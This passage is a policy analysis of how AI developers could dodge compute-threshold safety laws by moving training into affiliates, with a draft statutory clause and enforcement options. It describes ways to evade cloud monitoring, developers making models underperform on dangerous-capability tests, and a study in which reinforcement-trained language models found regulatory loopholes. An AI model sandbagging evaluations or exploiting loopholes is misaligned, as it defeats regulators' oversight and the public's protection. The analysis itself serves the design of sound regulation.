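A general anti-avoidance clause is useful because its drafters do not have to foresee each arrangement. It could cover a chain of sister companies, a sale of 51% of TuneCo to a friendly investor, or a structure that nobody has thought of yet.

An anti-avoidance rule based on intent would rarely harm investors or customers, because they have ordinary reasons for what they do. But ParentCo may also have had ordinary reasons for creating TuneCo, and the regulator would have to prove, as under the *Papa* decision, that ParentCo meant to avoid the law.

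A legislature can make this easier by putting the burden of proof on the company. If moving training to an affiliate took a model below a threshold, the law could presume that this was the purpose of the move unless ParentCo showed otherwise. It could also require a developer to report any transfer of a training programme within its group. Britain already requires tax advisers to disclose certain avoidance schemes, so that the tax authority learns of them early. A regulator that received ParentCo's report early enough could object before TuneCo's first release.

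The clause must also apply to companies outside the law's ordinary definitions. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the Federal Reserve's power to prevent evasions, which the Supreme Court confined to institutions the statute already covered.

### Rules on training by anyone

A rule can forbid training above a set number of operations without a licence, whoever does it. Such a rule makes company structure almost irrelevant, but it must specify how the operations are counted. If the limit were 10^26 operations for a single training run, neither run in case B would break it. To cover case B, the rule would have to forbid anyone to continue training a model once its total across all runs exceeded 10^26. The MIRI treaty instead solves the problem with a separate and much lower limit for post-training.

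A cumulative limit also applies to an independent customer or a university that starts from a large model, even if it adds only a few operations. This burden may be acceptable in a treaty meant to stop dangerous training altogether, but it would be excessive in a transparency law, because requiring a company to publish a framework makes sense only if the company knows how the model was built.

### A model clause

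The best combination for a law like California's would count operations by model and then ask whether one group performed enough of them. It would put the duties on the head of the group and exempt outsiders. One version would read:

1. A model's training operations include those used to train any earlier model whose weights it started from, whoever performed them. If one member of a training group distills another member's model, they also include the operations used to train that teacher model.
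2. A training group is the developer of a model if its members together performed more than 10^26 of the model's training operations.
3. A training group consists of a company, any company that controls it, that it controls or that shares a controller with it, and anyone who trains the model on behalf of one of them.
4. One company controls another if it can direct how the other trains or releases models, whether through shares, contracts, or the supply of money, weights or computing power. A company that owns at least half of another's voting shares controls it unless it proves otherwise.
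5. The company at the head of the group must ensure that the group performs the developer's duties for every version that a member releases.
6. Nobody joins a group merely by investing in a member, supplying it with computing power, or using its models on terms open to unrelated customers.
7. The regulator may change the number in paragraph 2, define control in more detail, and exempt classes of low-risk models.

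| Situation | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.06 × 10^26 by the group | ParentCo is responsible for TuneCo's version |
| Case B | 1.1 × 10^26 by the group | ParentCo is responsible for TuneCo's version |
| TuneCo distills the model instead | Same totals as above | ParentCo is responsible in both cases |
| Case B, but ParentCo owns 49% of TuneCo | 1.1 × 10^26, if ParentCo directs TuneCo's training | ParentCo is responsible if the regulator proves control |
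| An independent customer does TuneCo's work in case A | 2 × 10^26 by ParentCo, 6 × 10^24 by the customer | Nobody owes duties for the customer's version |
| An independent customer does TuneCo's work in case B | 9 × 10^25 by ParentCo, 2 × 10^25 by the customer | Nobody owes duties for the customer's version |

In the customer's version of case A, ParentCo's group performed more than 10^26 of the operations behind the model, so the group counts as the developer. But paragraph 5 limits the group's duties to versions its members release, and the customer is not a member. ParentCo must still assess its own model, including what customers might do to it.

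The last row shows a gap, where a model passes the threshold and nobody has to assess it, as under the present state laws. A legislature could close the gap with the direct duties that Williams and colleagues propose for downstream developers, provided it did not limit those duties to modifications of models that the law already covers. It might also wait, because ParentCo can't easily exploit the gap. If ParentCo paid the customer to do the work, the customer would be acting on ParentCo's behalf and would join the group.

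Paragraph 7 allows exemptions because counting the teacher model would otherwise bring even a tiny distilled phone model under the rules. The regulator could exempt small models that score poorly on tests of dangerous abilities, though it would have to watch for developers that make a model underperform on purpose.

Paragraph 5 could also produce an odd result for an investment fund. If the fund owned 60% of each of two start-ups, and one heavily fine-tuned the other's model, the fund would be responsible for the safety framework. It could have one of the start-ups write the framework, but would remain liable if the start-up failed to do so. That liability seems fair, given the fund's control over both companies. The rule would not affect the fund's minority holdings unless the fund directed their training.

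### Computation records

The clause depends on knowing how many operations went into a model, so a developer should keep a record for each model and pass it on with the weights. The record would list each stage of training, the company that performed it and the method used to count operations. ParentCo already has most of this information because it has to plan and pay for the training.

In case B, a dishonest group could bring its total from 1.1 × 10^26 operations down to the threshold by omitting only about 9% of them, perhaps by relabelling some as discarded experiments, whereas in case A it would have to omit more than half. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore concentrate on models that developers report as just below the threshold.

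### Customer checks by cloud providers

Developers often rent computing power, so cloud providers could give a regulator independent evidence of how much training took place. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these providers as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Under a "know your customer" rule like those in banking, a provider would verify its largest customers' identities and keep records of their use.

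The weakness of such a rule is that a customer can split the work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three ways to do so:

- **Sequential workloads:** one account trains a model part of the way, and another account continues from the same weights.
- **Disaggregated workloads:** several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and periodically combine the results.
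- **Masking:** a customer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation.

Case B is a sequential workload split between two companies. Seferis and Fist think this kind of split is the easiest, because the technical work hardly changes. They conclude that a regulator could probably detect all three cases if providers record basic measurements for each job, check who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise argues that information sharing between so few companies could expose a developer that splits its training among them.

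#### Why fine-tuning is harder to detect

The method depends on the size above which providers must report a job. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, they would report both companies' work in case B, but not TuneCo's 6 × 10^24 operations in case A. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects that publishing a threshold shows people exactly how to avoid the checks, since they can divide the training into pieces below it.

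Seferis and Fist answer that their method only has to slow evasion, not make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and count the method as a success if it forces an evader to take at least three years. This standard is reasonable for a full training run but not for fine-tuning, because TuneCo could finish its work in case A in under a year without exceeding the limit in the remote access rule.

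One suggestion is that providers report customers by identifier instead of legal name to protect privacy. ParentCo and TuneCo would then appear as two unrelated customers, even if every provider reported accurately. To link them, the central body would need to know who owns each customer, or the providers would have to compare the weights TuneCo uploads with those ParentCo downloaded.

Training a model in several places at once is also becoming more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained over the internet on separate groups of computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Infrequent exchanges leave less of a pattern for a provider to notice, and a developer could space them even further apart.

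Software can help identify training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work. The method is also less accurate when training is spread across providers, and a customer that one provider turns away can divide its work among several others.

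#### Other limits of the cloud approach

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres. If ParentCo did the same, no outside provider would see its training or TuneCo's, so a regulator would need the right to inspect its data centres. *Certified Safe* recommends random and routine audits of large data centres for this reason.

Another objection to customer checks by cloud providers is that they conflict with privacy regulation, a view that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. This objection is stronger against reading customers' data than against recording who rented thousands of chips.

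*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews earlier proposals and concludes that such intermediaries are necessary but insufficient. Customers who only use a finished model send many small requests, often automatically, which makes them harder to check than a customer who books a cluster for months. People can also run capable open-weight models outside the major clouds. Customer checks are therefore better suited to detecting TuneCo's training than to identifying who uses its model afterwards.

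### Ownership registers

A cloud provider or regulator can connect TuneCo to ParentCo only if it knows who owns TuneCo. Exporters faced the same problem under the 50% rule. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that the rule expanded the restrictions from over 3,000 companies on two BIS lists to tens of thousands, most of which are not on any list.

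The United States has no register that would fill this gap. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report. TuneCo might have escaped even the original rules, which exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in revenue and an American office. The register was also closed to the public, so a cloud provider could not have looked TuneCo up in it.

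New York's AI law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates a small ownership register. A privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. If its parent is publicly traded, it has to list only owners of 50% or more. TuneCo would have to name ParentCo under either rule if it filed a statement, but it probably doesn't have to file one.

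The simplest improvement would be to require each large developer to list the companies it controls, as well as its owners. ParentCo's statement would then name TuneCo, so the state would not have to find it. This would add little work for ParentCo, which already prepares group accounts. The list should also include companies that train models for ParentCo under contract, since a share register would not show them.

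### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that ParentCo's managers make TuneCo's decisions even if every document indicates otherwise. *Certified Safe* cites the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests in 11 million vehicles. The company gave regulators false and incomplete explanations until August 2015, when an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the software.

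California's protections for AI safety staff apply to frontier developers, so they may not cover anyone at TuneCo. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final text has no such protections. A better rule would protect employees and contractors of every company in the training group. It would also protect reports about where the group does its training, because an employee may learn of the arrangement long before there is a dangerous incident to report.

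Rewards for whistleblowers can help too. *Certified Safe* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. But the Commission pays only if the penalties exceed $1 million, and the reward is 10 to 30% of what it collects. If an AI regulator copied that programme, an employee who exposed a single violation with a $1 million fine would receive nothing.

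### Outside auditors

An auditor can compare ParentCo's records with the model, but must first examine the model the public uses. *Certified Safe* warns of "model substitution", in which a developer has one model certified and releases another. With a subsidiary, this can happen without deception, because the auditor could test ParentCo's model thoroughly and report the results honestly while the public used TuneCo's version.

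The audit contract should cover every version the group releases. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and later check that the released model has the same one. A different fingerprint would show that someone had modified the model after the test, but it would not prove that the model was dangerous, since even a trivial update changes the fingerprint.

*Certified Safe* also recommends that the regulator repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without announcing which ones in advance. This matters more if ParentCo pays the auditor, who may then hesitate to ask about an awkward subsidiary. The proposal rates secret training as fairly manageable, because large runs are hard to hide, but rates unapproved release as a serious problem, particularly when a company uses the model only internally. Fine-tuning falls between the two in seriousness, because it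 uses far less computation than the original run and is therefore easier to hide.

### When a fixed fine fails to deter

Suppose ParentCo can gain G dollars by breaking a rule, and the maximum fine is F. If p is the probability that the state detects the violation and imposes that fine, the expected penalty is p × F. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is greater than G, so p has to exceed G / F.

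Assume that skipping the risk assessment for one release gains the group $5 million, mainly because the product goes on sale earlier. This figure is modest, since ParentCo's revenue is about $5.5 million a day.

| Maximum fine | Probability needed to deter a $5 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | Even certainty is not enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | Even certainty is not enough |
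| $10 million (New York before the 2026 amendment, first violation) | Above 50% |
| $30 million (New York before the 2026 amendment, later violations) | Above 17% |
| About $60 million (EU, if the group's turnover counts) | Above 8% |
| $90 million (RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 30 days) | Above 6% |

The state could charge ParentCo with several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. But a fixed maximum fine deters companies less as they grow, because the gain from an early release rises with revenue and the maximum does not. A fine based on the group's turnover, or on the profit from the violation, avoids this problem.

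Higher fines can also make a subsidiary more attractive. Suppose the state detects 20% of violations. With a $1 million fine, breaking the law costs ParentCo an expected $200,000, so it would pay at most that much to move its training lawfully outside the statute. With a $30 million fine, the expected penalty is $6 million. ParentCo would then rather comply, which costs $5 million, and would pay lawyers up to $5 million to avoid the duty to comply. A legislature that raises the fines should therefore fix the definitions at the same time. In case B, where nobody has a duty, no fine would deter the group.

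### Precise rules, broad standards and AI that finds loopholes

A precise rule, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations or 50% of the shares, lets a company know in advance whether the law applies and how to stay outside it. A broad standard, such as acting "on behalf of" a parent, is harder to plan around but leaves honest companies less certain about whether it applies to them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a computation threshold is particularly likely to drift from its purpose because computation is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 partly addressed this by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard might have covered a strong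 distilled model, regardless of how much computation its own training used. Legislators later replaced it with the $100 million cost condition, which made the bill's coverage narrower and more predictable.

#### The SocioHack experiment

The case for broad standards is stronger now that AI systems can search for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings, each with written regulations. Of these, 32 are based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed, with the fixes removed. One concerns the Texas two-step, in which a company splits in two and leaves its liabilities with the part that files for bankruptcy.

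The team used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to maximize its score under each set of regulations. They did not instruct it to look for loopholes. A second model worked out what each plan would achieve and scored it. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against that loophole and training continued.

The trained model rediscovered loopholes matching 61.25% of the real corrections, and about 91% of the strategies it found matched a real correction. Without the extra training, the same number of sampled plans matched 53.75% of the corrections, so the model already had most of this ability. When new rules were added, the model moved on to subtler loopholes.

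These results support a 2026 argument that AI systems will find loopholes faster than legislators can close them. A legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute, while a company can privately search the text for loopholes as soon as it appears. Finding them used to require expensive legal advice, which protected many imperfect laws. ParentCo could ask a model for a hundred ways to divide its training between companies and have its lawyers check the best ten.

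The experiment is limited evidence for this. Accounts of the historical loopholes were public, so the model may have remembered some of them. The experiment also tested plans against written rules, with no judge who could reject a plan for defeating the law's purpose, so it shows that precise rules are vulnerable but hardly tests broad standards. Companies may find standards easier to exploit than the comparison suggests, because a model can also produce plausible business reasons for any arrangement, and a regulator would have to examine each one.

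Regulators can also use a model to search for loopholes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the results could help to audit regulations. A legislature could run such a search on a draft bill before enacting it, using facts like those of ParentCo and TuneCo. This would probably have exposed the loophole in SB 1047's $10 million condition. The search would not find every loophole, and a company can repeat it later with a better model, so the regulator also needs the power to revise definitions without a new statute.

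#### Combining the two

The model clause uses precise rules for the common cases and a standard for the rest. A company that owns 100% of TuneCo can tell at once that the clause covers it. A company that cuts its stake from 51% to 49% gains little, because it still has to consider whether it directs TuneCo's training. Paragraph 6 gives ordinary customers and investors a fairly clear exemption.

The uncertainty would affect few companies, since few developers work at the frontier. A regulator could reduce it by giving advance rulings. ParentCo would describe its planned arrangement with TuneCo, and the regulator would state within, say, 30 days whether the two companies formed one training group. The ruling would bind the regulator only if ParentCo's description was complete and the facts stayed the same. The regulator should also publish a summary, so that other developers could rely on the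 reasoning and critics could object to a lenient ruling before it became a precedent.
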